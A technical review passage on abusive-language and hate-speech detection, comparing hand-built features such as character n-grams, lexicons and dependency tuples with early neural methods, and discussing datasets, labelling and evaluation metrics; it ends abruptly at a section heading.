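# Deep learning and feature engineering for detecting abusive language

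## The task, the data and the scores

Abusive-language detection is the task of automatically deciding whether a post, comment or message insults, threatens or demeans someone. It is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with human language. Much of the demand for it comes from websites that forbid abuse and receive more comments than their moderators can read. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) counted 63 million comments made on English Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015.

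Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), in *Tackling Online Abuse*, trace the field back to 1997, when Ellen Spertus wrote 47 rules about grammar and wording and used their output to train a program to recognise insulting messages. Later researchers counted words and letter sequences, then turned to neural networks that learn their own description of a text. From about 2019 they used pretrained language models, which are networks that learn from large amounts of general text before they are trained on labelled posts. Reported scores rose over this period, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects better detection, because the scores also depend on what the researchers called abuse, where they found their posts and how they counted errors.

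### What counts as abuse

Mishra and colleagues define abusive language broadly, as any expression meant to denigrate or offend a person or group. Hate speech is abuse that attacks people for a group identity such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. "You are a useless moderator" is abusive, and it becomes hate speech if the writer blames the uselessness on the moderator's religion. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) distinguishes abuse, which has an element of intention, from offensive language, which is wider because it doesn't need one. A fan who quotes a crude rap lyric may offend readers without attacking anyone. Toxicity is a still looser term, which Jigsaw, a Google unit, uses roughly for comments rude enough to drive other people out of a conversation.

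Schmidt and Wiegand (2017), in *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*, use "hate speech" as the umbrella term for nearly every kind of insulting content. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, point to messages that count as hate speech under one team's guidelines but as merely derogatory or offensive under another's.

Annotators can confuse labels even when they have careful definitions. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) gave paid online workers written definitions of offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying behaviour. The workers often confused "offensive" with "abusive", and both with "aggressive". The researchers merged those three labels into "abusive", kept "hateful", and dropped cyberbullying, partly because bullying means repeated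 behaviour and a single tweet cannot show repetition.

To simplify the competing labels, Waseem and colleagues proposed asking whether abuse is directed at a particular person or entity or generalised to a whole category of people, and whether it is explicit or implicit. Directed abuse usually contains a name, a username or a "you", which software can look for. Explicit abuse uses openly abusive words, while implicit abuse relies on insinuation, stereotype, metaphor or irony. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives an example of each. "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" is explicit, while "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" is implicit and contains only polite words. Both are directed; a remark that "those people" are good only for mowing lawns would be generalised and implicit.

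Word lists can catch much explicit abuse, but they may miss implicit abuse, which can contain no offensive words or use ordinary words as code. Waseem and colleagues describe forum users who adopted "Google" and "Skype" as code words for ethnic groups. A site can't blacklist these words without also blocking their ordinary uses.

### One post through a classifier

Most detection systems are supervised classifiers, which learn from examples that people have already labelled. Such a system might have to classify the post "You absolute idi0t, log off", in which a zero replaces the letter o.

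People first label the data. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten crowd-workers judge whether each Wikipedia comment in their sample contained a personal attack. If seven out of ten say yes, the usual practice is to record the majority answer as a 1. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried recording the split itself, 0.7 for "attack" and 0.3 for "not an attack". In all four designs they compared, classifiers trained on the split labels did better, even at predicting the majority answer.

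Next, something has to turn the post into numbers. In a hand-built pipeline a researcher decides what to measure, which is called feature engineering. Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016), in *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, measured a great deal:

- every run of three to five consecutive characters (character n-grams), plus single words and word pairs;
- the length of the comment and its counts of capital letters, punctuation marks and web links;
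- the number of politeness words, and the number of words on lists of insults;
- grammatical links between words, which can tie an insult to a group named several words earlier.

The insult count for the example post is zero unless the list includes "idi0t". The character n-grams do better because "idi" occurs in both the misspelling and the correct word.

The classifier then learns a weight for each feature. In logistic regression, a common choice in hand-built systems, it adds up the weighted features to a sum s and squeezes that sum into a score between 0 and 1:

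p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the feature values, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], over all the labelled posts, where y is each post's label. The choice of label affects how confident the classifier becomes. If y is 1, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes p towards 1. If y is 0.7 because people disagree about the post, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7 (about 0.61, with natural logarithms) and more than twice as high at p = 0.99 (about 1.39).

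If the trained classifier gives the example post a score of 0.58, someone still has to choose the threshold above which the site acts. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, the threshold at which false alarms and misses were equal in number on randomly drawn comments. The example post would therefore be flagged. At that threshold, the classifier flagged 63% of all attacks, and 63% of the comments it flagged were attacks. About 0.9% of random Wikipedia comments are attacks, so 10,000 comments would contain about 90. The classifier would also flag about 90 comments, of which about 57 would be attacks and 33 would be false alarms, and it would miss about 33 attacks. A site that deletes flagged posts automatically would presumably want a higher threshold than one that sends them to a human moderator.

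A neural pipeline keeps the labels and the threshold, but it learns features from the data instead of using ones that people have listed. The network gives each word, or piece of a word, an embedding (a list of numbers, learned so that similar items lie close together), and further layers combine the embeddings into a representation of the whole post. An early system, which Djuric, Zhou and colleagues described in 2015 in *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings*, combined parts of both designs. They trained a neural model to predict each word in a Yahoo comment from the five words on either side and from the comment as a whole. This produced 200 numbers per comment, which they fed into an ordinary logistic regression. Disguised spellings of a swearword ended up near one another, although nobody had listed them.

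A pretrained language model has already learned much of its representation of text before fine-tuning adjusts it on labelled posts. A model that works from a written prompt may need no labelled posts for training, but evaluating its answers still requires them.

### Counting the errors

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either of the two is low. If F1 is also computed for the clean class, the class scores have to be averaged. Macro F1 gives every class the same weight, whereas weighted F1 weights each class by its number of posts.

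The choice of average can hide a classifier's failure to find any abuse. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 comments are abusive and a classifier labels all 10,000 clean. Its accuracy is 94%. For the clean class, its precision is 0.94 and its recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.97. For the abusive class, F1 is 0. The weighted F1 is 0.94 × 0.97, or about 0.91, which would look respectable in a results table, but the macro F1 is only about 0.48.

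Suppose a classifier flags 700 comments and is right about 420 of them, for a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.70. Compared with a classifier that flags nothing, accuracy rises only from 94% to 95.4% and weighted F1 from 0.91 to 0.96, while macro F1 rises from 0.48 to 0.81.

Real results show the same effect in a milder form. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for a classifier that sorted tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. For hate speech, the rarest class and the one the researchers most wanted to find, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51.

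AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier gives a random abusive post a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This makes AUC useful for comparing models, but it also tends to make them look too good when abuse is rare. Wulczyn and colleagues' best Wikipedia classifier had an AUC of about 0.97 on data enriched with attacks, but more than a third of its flags were wrong on random comments at the threshold described above.

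Kappa measures the labellers instead of the classifier. It corrects their raw agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is for two labellers and Fleiss's kappa is for more. Correcting for chance agreement matters because most comments are not abusive, which is also why accuracy misleads. Two people who each mark a random 6% of comments as abusive, without reading any, will agree on about 89% of the comments, but their kappa will be around zero. The crowd-workers whom Nobata and colleagues tried out had a raw agreement of 0.867 but a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.401.

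### The datasets

Founta and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label, so with a purely random sample, annotators must be paid to read many tweets to find a few examples. Most teams therefore search for abusive content instead of relying on random sampling alone.

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, searched Twitter for slurs and contentious terms, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks. Nine accounts wrote all the racist tweets they found. Davidson and colleagues sampled tweets containing words from Hatebase, a public lexicon of hate terms. Wulczyn and colleagues supplemented a random sample of Wikipedia comments with comments by users who had been blocked for personal attacks. Attacks made up 0.9% of the random sample and 16.9% of the blocked users' comments.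 Founta and colleagues mixed about 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 that had a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word.

HatEval, a 2019 competition on hate speech against immigrants and women, adjusted the balance between hateful and other tweets the most. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) report in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* that only about 10% of the tweets they labelled were hateful, and that they deliberately over-represented these in the published data.

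| Dataset | Source | Size | Labels | Share of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, Djuric and colleagues | Yahoo Finance comments | 951,736 | hate speech, clean | 5.9% |
| Yahoo, Nobata and colleagues (main sets) | Yahoo Finance and News comments | 759,402 Finance; 1,390,774 News | abusive, clean | 7.0% Finance; 16.4% News |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 16,914 | racist, sexist, neither | 32% (12% racist, 20% sexist) |
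| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | 24,802 | hate speech, offensive, neither | 5% hate speech; 76% offensive |
| Wikipedia talk pages, Wulczyn and colleagues | Wikipedia discussions | 115,737 | personal attack or not | 11.7% |
| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | about 80,000 | abusive, hateful, spam, normal | 18.5% (11% abusive, 7.5% hateful) |
| HatEval (English part), Basile and colleagues | Twitter | 13,000 | hateful or not; target; aggressive or not | 42% |

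The figures in the last column depend mostly on how each team collected its posts, so they are a poor guide to how common abuse is on the site. Because these figures differ, scores from different rows are not comparable. Labelling every post clean gives 94% accuracy on the first Yahoo set and 58% on the HatEval test set. Partly for this reason, the HatEval organisers ranked entries by macro F1, on which labelling every post clean scores about 0.37.

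The labels also differ in meaning, even when they share a name. Waseem and Hovy used eleven criteria, including defending xenophobia and criticising a minority without a well-founded argument, while Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred or is intended to humiliate. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared classes across datasets by averaging the embeddings of the words in each class. They found that Davidson's hate speech class was far from Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism classes.

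The standard way to test a classifier is an in-dataset test, in which researchers train it on part of a collection and score it on the rest. In cross-validation, they repeat this until every part has been held out for scoring. The held-out posts come from the same search terms and months as the training posts, and the same people labelled them. A cross-dataset test scores the classifier on a collection that was gathered or labelled separately. Yin and Zubiaga regard this as the more realistic estimate of how a classifier will perform in use, though a low score may partly reflect differences in how the two teams defined abuse.

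Researchers have drawn three different lessons from experiments on these datasets. Work by Nobata and colleagues supports the view that hand-built features are enough. Their regression model beat a neural approach on the same comments, and character n-grams already handle much of the disguised spelling that word lists miss. Djuric and colleagues argued early on that learned representations are better, because they group related words and spellings that no researcher would think to list. Others suspect that the data matter more than either method. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that scores on popular datasets fall a long way under more realistic conditions, with less of the bias that focused sampling introduces. These views are not strictly exclusive, since a pretrained model could be the best detector available even if most of its published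 score came from the choice of test posts.

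## The case for hand-built features

Defenders of hand-built features argue that these are enough to catch most abuse, because abusers' wording and spelling are recognizable, and that classifiers built on them need little compute and are easy to inspect. Between 1997 and 2016 they tried features ranging from full grammatical analysis to three-letter fragments, and the fragments worked surprisingly well.

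### Rules about wording

Searching for obscenities, the obvious way to find abusive messages in 1997, worked badly. In *Smokey*, Spertus (1997) studied 1,222 messages sent through the feedback forms of three political websites. Only 12% of the abusive messages, or "flames", contained vulgarities, and over a third of the vulgar messages weren't flames. Some of those swore about a politician whom the site's owner also disliked.

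Smokey, her prototype, ran each sentence through a grammatical parser and then applied 47 rules. One rule looked for "you" next to a noun phrase, as in "you bozos". It matched 30 sentences, 53% of which came from flames, although flames made up only about 7% of the messages. "You guys" had a separate rule because people usually meant it kindly. Other rules looked for short commands such as "get lost", condescension, and stock epithets such as "get a life". Some looked for friendly signs such as praise and thanks. Smokey added up each rule's results across the sentences in a message, so each message became a list of 47 numbers.

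Spertus used C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, to turn the numbers into a short series of tests, based on 720 messages that people had rated. One test flags any message that contains both a stock epithet and certain other insulting words. On a separate batch of messages, excluding those that the raters disagreed about, Smokey caught 18 of 28 flames (64%) and passed 422 of 432 harmless messages (98%), so 10 of the 28 messages it flagged were harmless.

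Spertus also fitted a linear regression to the same features. It did very well on held-out messages from the first batch but found only 39% of the flames in the second. She suspected that her own tuning was to blame, because whenever Smokey had missed an insulting adjective in the first batch, she had added the word by hand. The features therefore suited those messages better than any others. Researchers who write features while looking at the data can overfit (learn the quirks of their examples), much as a learning program can.

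Smokey also parsed "Cool page" as an instruction to cool a page, and no rule caught "G E T O V E R I T" because of its spaces. Some rules needed rewriting for each site. A crude name for the politician Newt Gingrich was a flame when sent to a conservative site, but not when sent to NewtWatch, which existed to criticise him. Smokey therefore needed a list of each site's "villains".

Later systems relied less on rules and more on the words of the posts. Nobata and colleagues describe a 2009 harassment detector by Dawei Yin and colleagues as one of the first works on abusive language. The detector fed n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) to a supervised classifier and kept some hand-written search patterns. Unlike Smokey, it also used the abusiveness of the preceding sentences as a feature, which gave the classifier a little context.

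### Linking an insult to its target

N-grams capture only adjacent words. In the invented sentence "Moderators on this site are lazy, overpaid clowns", no run of three words contains both "moderators" and "clowns". A dependency parser can link them by identifying the grammatical relations between words. It can attach "moderators" to "are" as the subject and "clowns" to "are" as the complement. Joining the three produces the tuple are–moderators–clowns, which a classifier can use as a single feature however many adjectives come before "clowns". "Moderators should ban clowns" contains the same two nouns, but its tuple is ban–moderators–clowns, so a classifier can tell the insult from the request.

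A 2012 system combined such links with word lists. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Language in Social Media to Protect Adolescent Online Safety*, drew up a list of 359 strongly offensive words, worth 1 point each, and another of 251 weakly offensive words such as "stupid", worth half a point. If the parser links an offensive word to "you" or another term for a person, its points double. If the parser links it to another offensive word, they rise by half. The sentence's score is the sum

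O = Σ (points for the word × multiplier for its grammatical links)

and the system flags any sentence that reaches 1. "This game is stupid" scores 0.5 and passes. "You stupid" scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is enough for a flag. The arithmetic can also go wrong: in "fake and stupid", said of a video, each weak word raises the other, for a total of 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

On 1,700 sentences from YouTube comments, the system reached a precision of 98.24% and a recall of 94.34%. The best recall among the simpler methods was 66%, from checking whether a sentence contained both an offensive word and a term for a person. Many offensive sentences are commands, which this check can miss because they leave out the "you".

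These figures are remarkable, but there is a reason to discount them. Chen and colleagues defined an offensive sentence as one that contains a strongly offensive word, or a weakly offensive word that describes another user. Their system applies almost exactly the same rule. The test therefore measured how well the lists and the parser carried out the rule, and provided little evidence of whether readers would agree with it.

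A second experiment came closer to that question. Three volunteers judged whether particular users were offensive, and the researchers predicted these judgments from the sentence scores and features of each user's style. For users who never used strongly offensive words, precision and recall were both about 78% on a sample that was half offensive. The sentence scores worked better than a plain count of weakly offensive words for these users, but the plain count worked better for users who did use strong words.

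Warner and Hirschberg (2012) had a similar surprise in *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web*. While trying to detect antisemitic paragraphs, they noticed that the same word could appear in hateful and harmless ones. This made the task resemble word-sense disambiguation, in which a program decides from context whether "bank" means a lender or a riverside. For context, they gave their classifier the words on either side, their parts of speech, groups of similar words, and anything within ten words, which came to 3,537 features after pruning.

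The full feature set reached an F1 of 0.47 on 1,000 paragraphs. Using only the 272 single words raised F1 to 0.59, and keeping just the 13 that pointed towards antisemitism raised it to 0.63, which matched the human annotators. The strongest of the 13 was "television", because conspiracy theories about the media made up much of the sample.

This is weak evidence, because only about 90 of the paragraphs were antisemitic. The scores also depend on labels that one of the two researchers had corrected after finding apparent mistakes. On the uncorrected majority labels, the 13 words scored 0.12 and the full set scored 0.14. Warner and Hirschberg took their low recall as a sign that their grammatical analysis was too shallow, and suggested that deeper parsing might reveal the patterns they had missed.

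### Words, characters and counts

The simplest feature is a match with a lexicon, a list of words marked as abusive. A site can flag every post that contains a listed word, or it can learn a weight for each word in training, so that a slur counts for more than a mild insult. The second method is better, but neither can detect an abusive word that isn't on the list. Swearing is also a poor guide to hostility in some places. Schmidt and Wiegand cite a study of social media in which 48% of the discussions were not abusive according to most annotators, although they reportedly contained a high percentage of profanity.

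Word n-grams take their vocabulary from the training posts instead. Pairs of words help where single words mislead. For example, they distinguish "shut up" from "shut the door", which share the word "shut". But longer sequences rarely recur, so the classifier has too few examples of most of them to learn reliable weights.

Researchers often adjust the raw counts so that common words don't swamp telling ones. *Ben-Misandry*, a 2026 work on gender hate in Bengali comments, uses a standard formula for this called TF-IDF. In *Ben-Misandry* (2026) the value of a term t in a comment d is

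tfidf(t, d) = (1 + log tf(t, d)) × log(N / df(t))

where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the comment, N is the number of training comments and df is the number that contain the term. With 10,000 training comments, a word that occurs once in a comment and appears in 100 of them is worth log 100, or about 4.6. A word that appears in 9,900 of them is worth about 0.01.

Character n-grams apply the same idea to letters. "Stupidity" contains seven runs of three characters: stu, tup, upi, pid, idi, dit and ity. "Stup1dity" contains stu, tup, up1, p1d, 1di, dit and ity. Four of the seven are the same, so a classifier that has learned to treat the correct spelling as a sign of abuse will treat the disguised one as a weaker sign. A classifier that uses whole words treats "stup1dity" as a new word, unrelated to "stupidity".

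The protection weakens as the runs get longer. The two spellings share two of their six runs of four characters and none of their five runs of five, because every run of five includes the changed letter. Spacing the letters out, as in "s t u p i d", removes all the overlap. Short runs also occur in harmless words, such as "stu" in "student" and "ity" in "city", so the classifier must learn from many examples which combinations matter.

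Surface counts can catch some of what the fragments miss. Nobata and colleagues counted one-letter words, which are more frequent when someone puts spaces between the letters of an insult, and words with symbols in the middle. They also counted words missing from an English dictionary and modal verbs such as "might", which can show how confident a writer is. None of these counts identifies abuse by itself. They indicate that a post has an unusual form, and the classifier relies on other features for evidence of why.

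### The Yahoo comparison

The strongest evidence for hand-built features comes from Nobata and colleagues, who in 2016 tested four kinds of features on the same comments: n-grams, "linguistic" features (surface counts and word lists), syntactic features and embeddings. They added embeddings to see whether learned features would help the others. To weight the features, they used a regression model in Vowpal Wabbit, a program that learns quickly from very large numbers of features.

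For their main Finance and News collections, they trained the model on 80% of the comments and tested it on the rest. They also ran it on the earlier Yahoo Finance data that Djuric and colleagues had used for their comment embeddings, with five-fold cross-validation as before.

| Features | Finance, F1 | News, F1 | Earlier data, F1 | Earlier data, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon, simple lookup | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.537 | – |
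| Lexicon, learned weights | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.760 |
| Linguistic | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.512 | 0.646 |
| Word n-grams | 0.722 | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.853 |
| Character n-grams | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| Syntactic | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.651 | 0.790 |
| Averaged word embeddings, from Yahoo comments | 0.653 | 0.698 | 0.671 | 0.841 |
| Averaged word embeddings, from news text | 0.602 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.785 |
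| Comment embeddings | 0.680 | 0.758 | 0.672 | 0.852 |
| All features | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.783 | 0.906 |
| Djuric and colleagues | – | – | – | 0.801 |

Character n-grams were the best single kind of feature on all three collections. Compared with character n-grams alone, combining all the features raised F1 by about 7 points on Finance and 5 on News, but on the earlier data it raised F1 by less than 1 point and AUC from 0.904 to 0.906.

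Nobata and colleagues overstated their result when they presented it as a win over deep learning. The system they beat was shallow, without the stacked layers that the term now implies. Their own comment embeddings, which came from a similar method, scored an AUC of 0.852 on the same data. Djuric and colleagues' word-count baseline had reached only 0.789, while Nobata and colleagues' word n-grams reached 0.853. A good part of the gap between the two papers seems to come from how carefully each team built its system, whether it used embeddings or word counts.

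The labels may also have inflated the scores of n-grams more than those of embeddings. *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?* (Mehdad and Tetreault, 2016), which reused the earlier data, reports that some labels came from Yahoo's raters, some from users who had flagged comments, and some from automatic detectors of abusive patterns. Such detectors presumably respond to particular strings of text, so a classifier that looks at strings could get part of its score by relearning the detector. Nobody has reported how large this effect was.

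Nobata and colleagues also tested the model on 2,000 comments, half abusive and half clean, that three trained people had each labelled. F1 was 0.826, so the approach did not depend entirely on the automatic labels. F1 was 0.839 on the comments where all three people agreed, but only 0.431 on the 234 where they split two to one. A low score is to be expected when the correct label is in doubt, but it suggests that the classifier is least useful for the decisions moderators find hardest.

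Abusive vocabulary changes, so a classifier that works today may miss next year's insults. To measure this, Nobata and colleagues split a year of comments into consecutive slices of 20,000. They compared three ways of classifying the comments in each slice: the original model without updates, a model trained only on the previous slice, and a model trained on all earlier slices.

The third method performed best on both Finance and News. By the final slice it led the original model by about 5 points of F1 despite having less training data, so recent comments helped more than a larger number of old ones. Most of the benefit came within the first few slices. The models trained on a single slice did worse, by 10 to 15 points on Finance. On News they trailed the original by only about 5 points, although it was trained on more than fifty times as many comments. That is a fairly good result for a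 site just starting to label its own data.

### What syntax added

On News, the syntactic features scored 0.748, slightly above word n-grams, but these features also contain words. A tuple such as are–moderators–clowns gives the classifier both the word "clowns" and its relation to "moderators", and the word alone may account for most of the score. Testing this would require removing the syntactic features from the full set and measuring how far the score fell. Nobata and colleagues report only the scores for each family alone and for all of them together, so their results don't show how much the grammatical relations add.

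Several of the teams Schmidt and Wiegand surveyed had used dependency features, but only Pete Burnap and Matthew Williams, in papers from 2015 and 2016, had reported that these significantly improved a classifier. Readers of the other papers could not separate the contribution of grammar from everything else. The teams also chose their dependency tuples differently, some keeping only those with an offensive word in them, and nobody had compared the choices.

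Wester, Øvrelid and colleagues (2016), in *Threat detection in online discussions*, ran the kind of test that was missing. Their data were 28,643 sentences from YouTube comments about religion and politics, of which 1,384 contained a threat of violence or support for one. They started with single words and added other features step by step, scoring each combination on development data:

- Single words alone gave an F1 of 0.612.
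- Adding dependency tuples raised it to 0.624, so grammar did carry some information.
- Adding word pairs to the single words instead raised it to 0.638.
- The best combination, at 0.666, was single words, their dictionary forms ("kill" for "killed"), word pairs and runs of three words.
- Adding dependency tuples to that combination lowered the score to 0.659.

The tuples' main weakness is that any exact combination of words is rare. To address this, they also tried replacing a word with its part of speech, so that a particular verb with "them" as its object becomes any verb with "them" as its object. This gives the classifier more examples of each pattern but removes the word that made the pattern threatening. It did not beat the best combination either, nor did using groups of synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.

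For threats, then, most of what the parser supplied was already available from neighbouring words. Part of the trouble was that the parser was designed for standard English. Wester and colleagues looked through a sample of mistakes and found that noisy spelling and grammar had caused problems before the classifier started.

The result is less decisive about whether runs of words help. On the held-out test sentences, single words scored 0.656 and the best combination scored 0.686, or 0.689 with a different classifier. With only 281 threats in the test set, neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that parsing was worth the effort here, but weaker reason to prefer the larger set of n-grams to single words.

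Threats tend to use a small stock of violent verbs, but Burnap and Williams's results suggest that grammar might help more where the harm lies in connecting a group to an insult. Nobody in this line of work showed that a parser could replace n-grams, and Nobata and colleagues' figures suggest that it is unlikely to do so on the earlier Yahoo data.

### Characters against words and recurrent networks

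Mehdad and Tetreault tested whether characters work better than words when everything else stays the same. They tried runs of one to five words and runs of one to five characters in two quite different classifiers, using the earlier Yahoo data.

The first was a support vector machine with an extra step. For each fragment g, they computed

r(g) = log (average count of g in abusive comments / average count of g in clean comments)

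If "idi" occurs on average 0.04 times in an abusive comment and 0.01 times in a clean one, r is log 4, or about 1.39. For a fragment equally common in both, r is zero. A comment's feature value for a fragment g is r(g) if the comment contains g and zero if not, so the classifier starts with a good estimate of which fragments matter.

A support vector machine then looks for the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. In its usual linear form, which *Ben-Misandry* also uses, it chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

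½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where xᵢ holds the features of comment i, yᵢ is +1 for abusive and −1 for clean, and C controls how heavily mistakes count. The first term keeps the weights small. The second is zero for a comment that lies on the right side of the boundary with room to spare, so training concentrates on comments that are wrong or close to the line.

The second classifier used recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word or character at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. Mehdad and Tetreault trained one network to predict the next word or character in abusive comments and another to do so in clean comments. They labelled a new comment abusive if the first network assigned it a higher probability than the second did.

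| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, words | 84 | 60 | 70 | 89 |
| Support vector machine, characters | 83 | 72 | 77 | 92 |
| Recurrent network, words | 59 | 72 | 65 | 82 |
| Recurrent network, characters | 60 | 78 | 68 | 85 |
| Larger recurrent network, characters | 68 | 68 | 68 | 85 |
| Nobata and colleagues, all features | 77 | 79 | 78 | 91 |
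| Combination of the best systems | 84 | 75 | 79 | 93 |

*All figures are percentages.*

Character features outperformed word features in both classifiers, by 7 points of F1 in the first and 3 in the second. The support vector machine's gain came entirely from recall, as one would expect if character features caught disguised words that word features missed. The researchers read through the cases where the two versions differed and found that character features did best on odd spellings, including mixtures of letters and digits.

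Mehdad and Tetreault say that their character system also outperformed Nobata and colleagues' much larger set of features. It scored higher on AUC, 92 to 91, but one point lower on F1. The two seem about equal, which suggests that the extra work of building the larger set brought little benefit.

The recurrent networks are a weak test of neural methods. They learned to imitate each kind of comment, while the support vector machine was trained directly to tell the two kinds apart. They were also small, and the larger one had 200 hidden units. The result shows that in 2016 a neural network could easily lose to a good simple method, but it doesn't show how well a network trained to classify the comments would do.

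### What the approach offers, and its limits

Supporters of hand-built features say that people who know a site blocks certain words will respell them, so a classifier should examine the characters within words. Mehdad and Tetreault argue that character n-grams spare site owners from writing endless rules and search patterns.

Word lists are also fast, which matters for a site that receives millions of comments. Chen and colleagues estimated that checking a sentence for listed words took about 0.07 milliseconds, while their parser-based system took roughly 10. Parsing only the sentences that contained an offensive word would bring the average down to about 2.6 milliseconds, which is still some 37 times slower than checking the list.

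Systems with hand-built features also work with modest amounts of data. Wester and colleagues had only about 1,100 threats to train on, and Nobata and colleagues' News models still performed acceptably when trained on 20,000 comments.

Hand-built features also let a person check what the classifier has learned. In Warner and Hirschberg's model, the strongest sign that a paragraph was *not* antisemitic was the word "black", presumably because paragraphs containing it tended to attack a different group. Anyone who reads that weight can see that the model has learned something about its sample that it would be unwise to rely on elsewhere. This advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. *Ben-Misandry* allows up to 50,000 character fragments, which is too many weights for a person to read, although one can still list the fragments that pushed a particular comment over the threshold.

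Such features remain in use, mostly beside newer models. *Ben-Misandry* tests them in 25 combinations of features and classifiers, and a linear support vector machine is the strongest of the older methods. Character fragments suit Bengali because its words take many forms, which supports Nobata and colleagues' guess that n-grams would be useful beyond English. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026), on offensive language among programmers, combines TF-IDF with measures of sentiment and politeness and compares the resulting classifiers with BERT, a pretrained language model.

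Researchers acknowledged these systems' limits. Mehdad and Tetreault expected character-based features to lose their advantage on sites with little moderation, where users don't need to disguise insults. All of their methods missed some comments in which the word that signaled abuse was rare or the abuse was subtle. Wester and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged some harmless sentences that contained several violent words, and Warner and Hirschberg's flagged a neutral question about what knowledgeable Jews say.

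Nobata and colleagues described abuse that runs across sentences and so can't be detected from any single fragment. For example, one sentence may name a group and the next wish harm on "them", which is hateful only if the reader knows who "they" are. They also found comments that were impossible to judge without the rest of the thread, and proposed using the article, the earlier replies and the commenter's history as further features.

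Smokey had failed to recognise sarcasm nineteen years earlier. One visitor told a website to keep up its efforts, "because I see them as truly benign and pointless", and Smokey's rules for praise matched the remark as a compliment. Spertus also predicted an "arms race" in which flamers would learn the published rules and word their messages to avoid them. She thought that filters would still be worth having because most flamers would never study them, particularly if each user had their own.

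## The case for neural networks trained on labelled posts

When abusive users keep changing their wording, developers have to keep adding hand-written features to a classifier. Supporters of neural networks prefer a classifier that learns its features from labelled posts. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation*, argue that systems without hand-written features or parsers are also easier to adapt to other languages and subjects.

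Word counts miss respelled insults, give a classifier little evidence about rare words, and ignore word order. For example, "You are stupid, I am not" and "I am stupid, you are not" have the same word counts. Character n-grams help with spelling and word pairs help with order, but both make the list of features even longer.

### Comment embeddings

According to Mishra and colleagues, Djuric and colleagues were the first to use a neural network to detect abuse. Their dataset of 951,736 Yahoo Finance comments had a vocabulary of 304,427 words, even after they removed capitals, common function words and special characters. A classifier based on word counts would therefore represent each comment as 304,427 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

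Djuric and colleagues got this down to 200 numbers with a method called paragraph2vec, which adjusts an embedding, or vector, for every word and every comment to maximise

L = Σ_d log P(d | w₁, …, w_T) + Σ_d Σ_t log P(w_t | the five words on either side, d)

where d is a comment and w₁ to w_T are its words. The first term rewards vectors that make it possible to predict which comment a set of words came from. The second rewards predicting each word from its neighbours and the comment. For a word in the middle of a comment, the model averages eleven vectors, one for each of the ten neighbours and one for the comment, to get v̄. It then calculates

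P(w | context) = exp(v̄ · v′_w) / Σ_u exp(v̄ · v′_u)

Here v′_w is a second vector for the word w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probability is high when v̄ and v′_w point in similar directions, so words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "idiot" and "idoit", end up with similar vectors. The model also placed "chit" near an obscenity it resembles. For a new comment, the model keeps the word vectors fixed and fits only a vector for the comment.

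The vectors raised AUC from 0.789 with plain word counts to 0.801, so out of 1,000 pairs of one hateful and one clean comment, the classifier would rank about 12 more correctly. The vectors also needed less memory and training time, though the researchers called the word-count result very competitive. They learned the vectors from all the comments, including those they later held out, which may have helped slightly even without the labels. Averaging discards the order of the neighbouring words, so the method addressed sparsity and spelling more than word order.

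### From words to a score

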